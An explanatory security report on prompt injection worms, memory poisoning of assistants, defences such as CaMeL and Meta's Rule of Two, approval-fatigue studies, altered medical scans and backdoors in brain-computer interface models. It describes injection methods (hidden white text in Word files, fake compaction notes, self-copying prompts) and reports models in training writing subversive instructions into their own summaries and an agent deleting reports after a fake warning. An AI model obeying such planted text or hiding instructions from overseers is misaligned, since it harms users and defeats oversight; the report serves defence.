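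Real companies have also tried to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) studied links to assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies. The links typically sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. None of the companies were criminals, but several gave health or financial advice, and one sold security products. Free tools let website owners add such a button without technical skill.

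Some of the 50 attempts may not have poisoned an assistant. Microsoft says that results varied between products and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour. It compares the technique to adware, software that forces advertising on people. Adware is mild for malware, but a criminal could use the same button to promote a fake bank.

Users can review the saved memories in most assistants' settings and delete any they don't recognise. A company can also search its email and chat logs for links that open an AI assistant with a prewritten request to remember or trust a source. If it finds one, someone may have clicked it, so the next step is to check that person's saved memories.

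Agents also store text in places that people are less likely to check. When a long task fills the space a model has for text, the agent replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. Cross reports that in one of OpenAI's simulations, a fake compaction note led an agent to remove a security scan from a build script. Willison describes an OpenAI report in which models in training wrote subversive instructions into their own summaries. This wasn't malware, because no attacker was involved, but anyone looking for malicious instructions should read these summaries as well as the saved memories.

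### Has anything spread outside a test?

Attackers have attempted persistence outside the laboratory, but there seems to be no public report of a self-copying prompt spreading among real victims. The closest case from 2026 is a worm for Copilot in Microsoft Word. Its discoverer, Håkon Måløy, hid instructions in a document in tiny white text. Joos (2026) explains in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Copilot ignores colour and font size when it reads a document. If someone uses the document as source material for a new one, Copilot may follow the instructions, alter the new text and copy the instructions into it. Måløy, quoted by Willison (2026) in *AI Worming through Word*, says the new document can then infect others even when the original is no longer present.

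Unlike Morris II, this attack worked on a product that people were using. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. Two attempts to fix it failed, and Måløy published his findings after 144 days but left out the text of the prompt. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* adds that the worm survived an upgrade of the model. To spread, it still needs somebody to choose an infected file as a source each time.

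On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had discovered prompts that made agents copy the prompts into emails, files and code comments. In one example, an agent replying to an email quoted the whole message, including its hidden instructions. In another, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. The tools were simulated, and Cross notes that the published examples show one agent copying the prompt, not a chain of agents infecting one another.

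Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the email security firm Barracuda found real phishing messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. It is unknown how many there were or how often they worked. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, from August 2026, Miessler still described a large outbreak as something that could happen once enough people let AI read their email.

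### Is it malware?

The case for calling promptware malware is that it can persist, spread and receive commands from an attacker. In 22 of Brodt and colleagues' 36 cases, it did at least one of these. In the other 14, it got into the system and did harm but didn't persist or spread.

Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026), a review of the paper's first version, objects to the label because there is no executable program, persistence is often a matter of chance, and spreading depends on how people and systems work together. Kodem also doubts that two analysts would assign the same stages to the same incident. The company sells software that controls what agents may do, so it benefits if buyers worry about permissions, but its objections are reasonable.

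The first three objections don't rule out malware, though. Viruses in Word documents spread for years through people who opened and shared infected files, and many were scripts inside the document. Exploits for ordinary software also sometimes fail. The lack of fixed code is a more important difference. Two emails with no words in common can give a model the same instruction, so a list of known bad messages helps much less than a list of known bad files.

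The best argument against calling prompt injection malware is that the label may lead people to buy the wrong defence, such as a scanner. But a person can accept the label without drawing that conclusion. mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) agrees that prompt injection is malware, but says that more training and giant lists of bad prompts won't help.

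Kodem also disputes the paper's idea that a model's refusal is the main barrier to an attacker. In its experience, what matters is which tools the agent can use, and many harmful attacks need no jailbreak. The paper's own table supports this. Its privilege escalation entry for EchoLeak lists only Copilot's automatic mixing of the attacker's email with other retrieved text.

The label is therefore useful after an attack, when it prompts a team to check what the instructions left behind and where they spread. It's a poor guide to prevention, for which the team should first ask what the assistant could do if it followed a stranger's instructions. Brodt and colleagues similarly advise defenders to assume that an injection will succeed and to limit the later stages of the attack.

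### Filters and trained resistance

A filter checks incoming text for hidden instructions before the model reads it. Filters are easy to add and rarely get in the user's way, but attackers keep finding new wording that evades them. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's existing prompt injection filter in Copilot. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including filters, with attacks that adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, though the developers of most had reported almost no successful attacks.

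Developers can also train the model itself to resist malicious instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful indirect injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Tests by human attackers may therefore greatly overstate how secure a product is.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train later models. The Hacker News (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections. That is a large improvement if it holds elsewhere, but OpenAI tested its own product, and an email assistant mainly faces indirect injections.

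Even a very low failure rate may not be enough when an attacker can keep trying for free. As an invented example, suppose that each malicious email has a 1% chance of working and that the attempts are independent. An attacker who sends 100 of them succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Filters and training are still worth having, because they stop careless attacks with little loss of function. But The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI doesn't expect to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the employee, so the employer limits what the employee can do.

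### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich that is designed on the assumption that some injections will get past the model. It uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and applies security rules based on this before every action.

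Suppose a programmer asks the assistant to find the meeting time in a customer's email and send it to a colleague, Maria. The first model plans to find the email, extract a time and send it to Maria. This model never sees the email, so instructions hidden in it can't add a step or a recipient, although the customer can still lie about the time.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, while an undefended system completed 84%. The guarantee covers only the actions and data flows that the rules describe.

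The loss may be larger in practice for jobs where the email determines what to do next. If a programmer says "deal with whatever this customer wants", a model that can't read the email can't make a useful plan. Brodt and colleagues judge that this kind of separation makes a system considerably less usable and takes considerable work to introduce. They also find that every defence in their review that prevents a stage of an attack, rather than only making it less likely, significantly reduces what the system can do.

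In a simpler version, one model makes a fixed plan before it reads any outside text. But an attacker can write instructions that take effect later, such as after the user's next message, when the assistant makes a new plan with the malicious text still in its context. The calendar attack on Google's assistant worked this way.

CaMeL also doesn't stop malicious instructions in a document from making the assistant summarise it falsely. A summary only requires the assistant to produce text, so a false one breaks no rule about tools or data. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee.

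### The rule of two for an assistant that reads email

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less precise but easier to apply to an existing product. It names three risky properties of an agent:

- It processes text from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of three capabilities in any one session: reading untrusted text, accessing private data, and changing things or sending data out. If it needs all three, it shouldn't work without supervision, which usually means that a person must approve its actions. The rule extends Willison's earlier warning about agents that combine untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. Meta's version also covers agents that delete or alter things without sending anything. Because it is a design rule, it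 has no benchmark score to compare with CaMeL's.

The team's agent has all three properties, because it reads mail from strangers, can look up customers and can send replies. The team can remove any one of them, but each choice costs something different:

| Property removed | What the assistant can no longer do | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Read customers' email | Plant instructions in a file that the team wrongly trusts |
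| Private data | Look up the sender's orders or earlier messages | Have it send false or abusive replies in the company's name |
| Changing and sending | Send replies, delete messages or update records | Falsify a summary or a draft |

Removing the first property would defeat the purpose of a support assistant. Accepting mail only from known customers doesn't remove it, because a criminal may control a customer's account or a customer may forward somebody else's text.

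Removing the assistant's access to private data is hard because the mailbox is itself private. The assistant would have to see one message at a time, with no way to search the others. This restriction could suit a tool that only sorts mail or answers general questions about opening hours.

For most support work, the team should remove the third property, the ability to send data out. The assistant would read the mail, look up the customer and draft a reply, and a person would send it. The team would lose automatic replies but could keep most of the time savings. It also has to block the less obvious ways of sending data out. The assistant's window must not load images or link previews from addresses in its answers, since EchoLeak got data out that way. The assistant also must not be able to open web pages.

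The rule should also cover saved memory. If the assistant can store a note while reading a stranger's email, the note may influence a later session in which the assistant can access private data and send messages. Each session would appear to follow the rule, but together they would have all three properties. The team should therefore turn memory off for the mail assistant or approve every entry.

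If the team wants some automatic actions, it can split the work between two agents. The first reads the email and fills in a form with an invoice number and one of five categories. Ordinary software checks that the number contains only digits and that the category is on the list. The second agent sees only the form, so a hidden instruction in the email can at worst cause the first agent to enter the wrong category or invoice number. The second agent can send a copy of the invoice, but only to the address already on file for that customer. A free-text field for comments would remove this protection, because the attacker could use it to pass instructions to the second agent.

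None of these arrangements prevents the assistant from misleading the person who reads its output. The phishing emails that Barracuda found are a threat even when the assistant can only summarise emails and has no permission to send anything. If the assistant describes a fake payment request as genuine, a programmer with access to the company's bank account may make the payment. For requests involving money, passwords or a change of bank details, the team should read the original email and confirm the request by calling the sender on a number the team already has.

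## Designing the step where a person approves

People can carry out the last step of an attack themselves, as when a programmer pays a fake invoice because the assistant described it as genuine. Malware infections can also be completed this way. Some people run a command because a web page or an AI told them to, and some approve an agent's action without checking it. Limits on the agent don't help when people run the command themselves, because the command runs with their permissions.

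### ClickFix and its AI forms

The Mac users in the ClawHavoc campaign who pasted a command into a terminal fell for a trick called ClickFix. As ESET (2026) describes it, the attacker shows the victim a fake problem, such as a frozen document, an error screen or a check that the visitor is human, and offers a quick fix. The fix is a command that starts the attack when the victim copies and runs it.

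In a version that ESET calls AI-fix, the page offers troubleshooting advice for a problem that doesn't exist. Attackers put these pages on AI companies' own services, including Anthropic's Artifacts, OpenAI's Canvas and Microsoft's Copilot Pages. The reader sees the company's real web address and assumes that the company's AI wrote the instructions. Checking the address, normally a good precaution, makes the page look safer than it is.

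ESET's detections of ClickFix rose by 108% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 (December to May in ESET's calendar). They remained below their level in the first half of 2025, when ESET (2025) reported an increase of over 500% and attributed nearly 8% of the attacks it blocked to ClickFix. These figures count what ESET's software detected, not how many people ran a command. ESET thinks the true total is higher, because it counts later stages of the same attacks under other names. It gives no separate figure for AI-fix, so the increase isn't evidence that AI made ClickFix more common. Recorded Future (2026) lists ClickFix-style tricks among the methods that ransomware groups used in the same period, but doesn't say how often they were used.

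An agent can pass on the same kind of instructions if it finds them in a malicious skill or repository. The user then reads them in the assistant's own window, possibly next to correct advice. ESET warns that attackers could also adapt the instructions so that agents carry them out themselves.

A realistic rule for the six-person team is that nobody runs a command from a web page or an assistant until they have found it in the software maker's own documentation, without following the assistant's link. A complete ban would not last, because programmers paste commands too often. No genuine website needs a visitor to run a command to prove they are human. The team should be just as suspicious of a page that asks for a web address from a sign-in. In a variant called ConsentFix, that address contains a code that gives the attacker access to the victim's Microsoft account, often without a password.

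### How carefully people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't accept everything. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

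Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and at some point one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so people protecting their own files may do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An independent repeat would be useful, but the true rate would have to be several times higher than the measured one for prompts to be a strong defence.

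Smaller studies also suggest that many people don't read the prompts. Only three of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said that they read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for an informed decision.

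Habitual approval was a problem before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research on warning fatigue, which found that people accept consent windows out of habit when the windows look like familiar boilerplate. It also cites evidence that how well a security warning works depends strongly on its design.

Even someone who reads every prompt may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. One agent ranked job candidates wrongly because of a hidden note in a CV, and another recommended a malicious Python package. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

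Among people who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% said they had noticed something or weren't sure. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every reply and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Li and colleagues report the group sizes inconsistently, as about 100 people for each type of warning and as 183, 60 and 60, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the finding that most people noticed nothing.

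Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants, and none of them noticed the malicious package. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's work but assume the agent worked honestly. Researchers have also misled radiologists with altered scans, which shows that experts in other fields are vulnerable too.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem without an attacker. Its 36 participants supervised a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were hard to see. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident. Some ran checks too general to reveal the fault, and others saw evidence of the fault but misunderstood it.

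In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, on websites designed to manipulate them. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of research on this kind of supervision, it helps people avoid manipulative pages but also narrows their attention and adds to their mental workload.

### Ask rarely

As an invented example, suppose that a programmer receives 50 requests a day, one in 5,000 is malicious, and the programmer catches half of the malicious ones. A malicious request arrives every 100 working days on average. The average time between those that get through is

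$$\frac{1}{50 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} \times 0.5} = 200 \text{ working days}$$

Now suppose that the agent no longer asks about safe actions, such as reading a file in the project. This leaves five requests a day, and all the malicious ones are still among them, so one in 500 is now malicious. If the programmer catches 90% of these, the time becomes

$$\frac{1}{5 \times \frac{1}{500} \times 0.1} = 1{,}000 \text{ working days}$$

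For six programmers with the same workload, one malicious request would get through about every 167 working days instead of every 33.

The improvement comes entirely from assuming that people catch a larger share of attacks when they have fewer requests to check. If the programmer still caught only half, one attack would get through every 200 days, as before, and the shorter list would only save time. The calculation also assumes that the agent never mistakes a malicious action for a safe one. If one malicious action in ten ran without a request, the interval between successful attacks would fall from 1,000 days to about 530.

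Anthropic's experiment gives the main assumption some support, because the testers refused more of the dangerous commands early in a session. But even then they refused only about 17%, far below 90%.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that people are better at spotting unwanted actions when they receive fewer approval requests. In the study, 113 participants who didn't work in software each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. Another 44 people received only ten requests, because a model had approved the rest, and they blocked 53.9%. However, 18 requests in about 11 minutes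 may be too few to cause much fatigue, and a $25 lounge pass is easier to excuse than a stolen password.

Yan also tested rules that users set in advance. The 35 people in this group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". They received about 11 requests each but blocked only 97 of 245 unwanted actions, or about 40%. Most of the rest went ahead because the user approved them when asked. Letting users set the rules therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions.

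The team should first look for approval requests that it can remove without relying on anyone's attention. An agent that works in a sandbox doesn't need to ask before changing a file there if the team can restore the file. The system should forbid some actions outright, such as sending keys to an outside address. When a programmer chooses "always allow", the permission should cover one folder or recipient rather than everything the tool can do, as in the system that *Options, Not Clicks* tested.

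An automatic check can handle part of the remainder. Anthropic uses a separate model that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. In Anthropic's early tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, a small sample that came mostly from overeager agents, not attacks. Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the check with synthetic cases. After Anthropic improved the check, it missed 7%. Anything it misses runs without a person seeing it, so the team still needs the limits on what the agent can reach.

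### Show the effect, not the agent's summary

Some requests look harmless because the approval prompt shows only the last step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the individual invoice entries into the report. The agent then asks for approval to send the report. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

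They tested four approval windows on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the window showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
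| The same facts, with their combined effect stated directly | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. The adjusted 95% interval for that difference ran from about 20 percentage points fewer malicious approvals to about four points more.

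The volunteers also had an unrealistic advantage because half of the requests were malicious. Even with the short description they refused 45%, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Some of that gap may exist because the two groups saw different requests, but people who rarely meet an attack probably also have less reason to look for one. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to daily work, though the comparison between windows is still useful.

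The description of an action's effect has to come from something other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues use a separate program that records the agent's actions and tracks which files the agent used to make others. In another test, this program detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If it misses a violation, the approval window won't warn the reviewer about it. An approval window may also fail to show what will actually run, so approval can't replace limits on the agent's permissions.

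A useful request for approval to send an email would show the real recipient, the attachments, where their contents came from and the original instruction. A request that says only "Run the set-up script" is not enough, because the script could contain anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggests that prompts show whether an action is recoverable. This would help a programmer decide which requests deserve more time.

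### Make the risky choice slower

Li and colleagues' interrupting alert worked better than a passive notice, but how much it helped depended on the task. The share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% to 40% when they were checking a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, but reached only 15% for travel bookings and email, where checking took more effort. If the groups had 60 people, each figure for the alert is based on only about 20, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, a pause is unlikely to help if people have no practical way to check the request during it.

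The alert also appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, which a real system would first have to detect. Participants who saw the stronger warnings but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign that somebody was protecting them. Adding a warning to every action could therefore do harm.

It makes more sense to slow down a few actions that are always risky, whether or not anything looks suspicious. For a payment, the approval window could leave the amount and account number blank and have the programmer enter them from the original invoice. The safe answer should be the default, and there should be no "always allow" button. These suggestions are inferred from the experiments, since Li and colleagues didn't test forced delays or typed confirmations.

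### Send high-stakes actions to a second person

None of these experiments tested a second approver, so this rule has the weakest evidence. A second person may help because they aren't in the middle of the task. Li and colleagues found that participants became so absorbed in finishing their work that they had little attention left for anything unusual.

If two people each miss half of malicious requests, and their mistakes are independent, a quarter of those requests will get past both. But if they read the same misleading summary, their mistakes won't be independent, and the second person may catch almost nothing that the first missed. The second person may also approve quickly because a colleague already has. The second approver should therefore see the evidence before learning the first person's decision, and should get it from another source where possible. For a change of bank details,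 the second approver could call the customer.

A team of six can't have a second person approve everything, but it could require one for payments to new accounts, releases to customers, deletion of live data and changes to the agent's own permissions. These actions should be rare enough that the second approver has time to check them properly.

### Does approval mainly shift the blame?

A vendor can easily add an approval prompt, and after an incident it can point out that the user clicked "yes". Microsoft and Anthropic reasoned similarly when they rejected Forever's reports about malicious projects on the grounds that the user had already agreed to trust the project. The experiments give this objection some force, because a vendor that knows most people approve even clearly dangerous commands can't reasonably treat every click as an informed decision.

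Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, agree that repeated prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", but argue that people are still necessary. For example, only the user knows whether they still need a folder of old files. An automatic check has to guess from a request that may be vague, and attackers may also be able to deceive the check.

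They also point out that 15 of the 21 company and open-source agent systems they studied ask for approval during a task, and take this as evidence that human approval is more reliable than the automatic alternatives. This is weak evidence, because vendors would also choose approval prompts if they mainly wanted to avoid blame. The count also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic made its automatic check the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

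Even when a decision needs human judgement, users are meaningfully responsible for approving it only if the window shows enough information to justify a refusal and they have time to read it. The designer is responsible for providing both, and should measure how often users catch a bad request.

The team can occasionally show a colleague a fake dangerous request that does nothing if approved, as Anthropic did with its testers. Practice may also make people more careful. In Li and colleagues' experiment, over 90% of those who noticed an attack after one of the stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future, although nobody checked whether they were. If most of the six programmers approve the fake request, telling everyone to read more carefully is unlikely to be enough, so the team should change the window or take that permission away from the agent.

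## Protecting systems in which a person relies on a display or an implant

Someone reading an approval window has to make a decision, which gives them some reason to look for a problem. A radiologist reading a scan is looking for disease and assumes that the image shows the patient as they are. Even if she does her job properly, malware that alters the image can lead her to send a healthy person for surgery or a sick one home.

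An attacker who can change what a trusted person sees can cause harm without controlling anything dangerous, because that person will carry out the harmful action in good faith. The malware can alter the data before an AI model reads them, the model's result, or only what the screen shows. In an implant, it could also act directly on the body, and the wearer can't open the device to see what it is doing.

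### CT-GAN: cancers added to scans and removed from them

A CT scan is a three-dimensional picture made from a stack of X-ray slices. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) presents software that adds signs of lung cancer to such a scan or removes them. A neural network redraws a small block of tissue in the scan so that it fits its surroundings. The process is fully automatic, so malware could run it on a hospital network with no internet connection.

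The researchers recruited three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience. They also tested a screening model that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer. In the first trial, the radiologists diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that 60 of them had been altered.

| Scans | Radiologists (three readings per scan) | Screening model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | Found cancer in 89 of 90 readings | Found cancer in all 30 |
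| 30 with cancer removed | Found none in 81 of 90 readings | Found none in 26 |
| 10 genuine, with cancer | Found cancer in 29 of 30 readings | Found cancer in all 10 |
| 10 genuine, without cancer | Found none in 30 of 30 readings | Found none in all 10 |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results. Its introduction gives slightly stronger results, reporting 94% for removals and claiming that the model misdiagnosed every altered patient. Either way, readers who were almost perfect on genuine scans were wrong about nearly all the altered ones. They thought that about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

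Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The attack still succeeded for 70% of added cancers and 90% of removed ones, according to the paper's results section, though the figures in its introduction are 60% and 87%. The warning did almost nothing to help the radiologists detect removals. In 30 judgements of places where the software had erased a cancer, they recognised two. They also suspected an erased cancer in five of 23 places where there had never been one.

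This was a small study of one disease, and doctors normally also use symptoms, earlier scans and other tests. A biopsy would probably show that an added tumour was fake, but the patient would have had an unnecessary procedure. Removing a tumour from a scan is more dangerous, because nobody who sees a clean scan has a reason to order another test.

The researchers also showed that an attacker could reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, they spent 30 seconds hiding a small device between its CT scanner and its network, then used it to intercept a scan of a medical dummy. The scan was sent unencrypted. The supplier of the hospital's imaging software, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was "not common practice". That was in 2019 or earlier, so a hospital should check whether its own network encrypts scans.

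There seems to be no confirmed case of an attacker altering a patient's scan to cause a wrong diagnosis. The 2026 paper *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes an explicitly hypothetical case in which intruders planted 47 fake images at a hospital.

### Can anyone spot an altered image?

More recent studies have tested larger groups of radiologists, mostly on images generated entirely by AI. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports on 17 radiologists from six countries. Only 41% noticed the fakes when they hadn't been told about them. Once they knew that the set contained fakes, they judged 75% of the images correctly on average, and more experienced radiologists did no better. Four AI models scored between 57% and 85%, so asking a chatbot whether an image is real wouldn't help much.

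Fakes that start from a real image are harder to catch. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to judge whether chest X-rays were real or synthetic. The radiologists caught 56.1% of the fakes made from a text description alone, but only 34.0% of those in which the AI had added disease to a healthy person's X-ray. Altering a patient's own image, as an attacker might, is closer to adding disease to a real X-ray than to making one from text. The radiologists also called 7.6% of the real X-rays fake.

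Software does better, at least in the laboratory. In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on CT scans altered by one AI tool and tested it on scans altered by others. This is the right test because a hospital won't know which tool an attacker will use. On average, the detector ranked an altered scan as more suspicious than a genuine one 92.0% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the best competing detector. All the scans came from one chest collection, which Mirsky and colleagues also used, and the detector has not yet been tested on scans from other hospitals' scanners or of other parts of the body.

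In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) did the same for chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, using ten editing tools to add or remove signs of disease. Their detector was right 99.2% of the time when trained on all ten tools, and 93.9% when trained on only six. But the test for the lower figure still included fakes from those six tools. If the detector did as well on those fakes as before, it caught only about 87% of the fakes from the other four tools.

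The detector also wrongly flagged about 7% of genuine images in that test. A hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would get about 14 false alarms a day, very likely for years without a real attack, and staff would soon ignore them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, adds that high detection scores come from controlled datasets and may not hold in practice. Detectors are more useful after a break-in, when a fair number of stored scans may have been altered and the hospital has to decide which to recheck.

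### Stuxnet's false readings

Attackers have already deceived people in a control room in this way. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Meanwhile, it replayed readings recorded during normal operation, so the operators saw nothing wrong. Stuxnet involved no AI, so it is a precedent only for the deception.

The operators would have needed a separate sensor, such as a vibration meter on the machine, with its own wiring and display. A second screen would not have helped if it took its readings from the same compromised controller.

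The same applies to a plant that uses an AI model to watch its sensors for anything unusual. Replayed readings look normal to the model because they were recorded when the plant was running normally. A program could look for exact repeats, since real measurements always contain some random variation, but an attacker could add variation to the replayed readings. An independent sensor makes the attack harder because the attacker has to compromise a second system.

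### What researchers have done to implants and brain interfaces

In March 2009 Mark Gasson, a researcher at the University of Reading, had an RFID chip in a glass capsule implanted in his left hand. The chip sends stored data to a nearby reader by radio, as a door card does. Gasson (2010) asked in *Human Enhancement* whether people with such implants could become infected with a computer virus. In April 2010 his team demonstrated a virus that could infect the chip wirelessly.

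News reports called Gasson the first human infected with a computer virus. Scientific American's *Could Human and Computer Viruses Merge, Leaving Both Realms Vulnerable?* notes that the experiment had no effect on his health. WeLiveSecurity's *viral implants not what you think* (2010), on a site run by ESET, objected that the chip merely had some bytes of malware in its memory. It is right about the mechanism, since a chip of this kind doesn't run the virus. The virus can do harm only if a computer that reads the chip mistakes the data for commands. Whoever runs the door readers should therefore treat data from an implant as untrusted, like text typed into a web form.

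Brain-computer interfaces rely on a model to turn a person's brain signals into commands. Many read the signals through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG), which needs no surgery. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model by poisoning its training data.

In earlier attacks on these models, the attacker had to time the interference to match each stretch of signal the model analysed. The trigger in the 2020 experiments worked without such timing, which removes a serious practical obstacle. The attacker still has to tamper with the training data and later get the trigger into the user's signal.

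In *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked the interfaces by filtering the whole signal instead of adding a pattern to it. Their attacks worked on three datasets from different kinds of interface. The filter triggered a backdoor in one version and made a model trained on clean data misread the signal in the other. An attacker could therefore mislead a device even if its manufacturer had proved that the training data were clean.

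These experiments used scalp signals, so they don't show how easily someone could interfere with electrodes inside the skull. But an attack could do harm even without an implant. The 2020 paper gives the example of a wheelchair that drives its user into danger. It also mentions tests for signs of awareness in patients who can't respond, where a manipulated result could lead to a misdiagnosis. Unlike a wheelchair user, who can at least tell that the chair has turned the wrong way, these patients have no way to dispute the result.

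### What is still conjecture

A deep brain stimulator sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. "Brainjacking" means changing the stimulator's settings without the consent of the patient or the clinician. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, published in 2018, describes this as technically feasible but, to its authors' knowledge, still hypothetical.

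The paper follows Pycroft and colleagues in separating blind attacks from targeted ones. In a blind attack, the attacker knows nothing about the patient and switches the stimulator off or turns it up far enough to damage tissue. In a targeted attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the patient's condition and device to influence how the patient behaves. Targeted attacks are more alarming but much harder to carry out. Because they depend on knowledge of the patient, hospitals have a reason to protect records of electrode positions and settings as carefully as the device itself.

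*Advancing Brain-Computer Interface Closed-Loop Systems for Neurorehabilitation*, a 2025 review, adds more ordinary threats. An attacker might eavesdrop on unencrypted signals, drain an implant's battery, or poison a model so that it fails to warn of a seizure. An attacker can drain the battery without understanding the brain, and replacing it may require an operation.

*Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) assesses the newer implanted devices. It rates attacks over a network as more likely than physical ones. It recommends encrypting data to and from the brain, minimizing network connections, requiring strong authentication for software changes, and ensuring that manufacturers can update an implant without surgery. Its threat model describes a hypothetical average device, so its likelihood ratings are informed guesses rather than counts of attacks.

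There seems to be no public report of a confirmed malicious infection of a patient's implant. The 2018 paper mentions documented attacks on insulin pumps and pacemakers, but the well-known ones were demonstrations by researchers. The lack of reports is reassuring but not conclusive, because doctors rarely examine implants for malware, and the effects of tampering with a stimulator might be mistaken for a failing battery or worsening disease.

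Clinical trials could also be a weak spot. *Mind the gap*, a 2025 paper on research with implanted interfaces, points out that most ethics boards that approve such trials have no security expert and may not notice the risk of hacking. A board could fix this by asking an outside security specialist to review the device before the first implant surgery.

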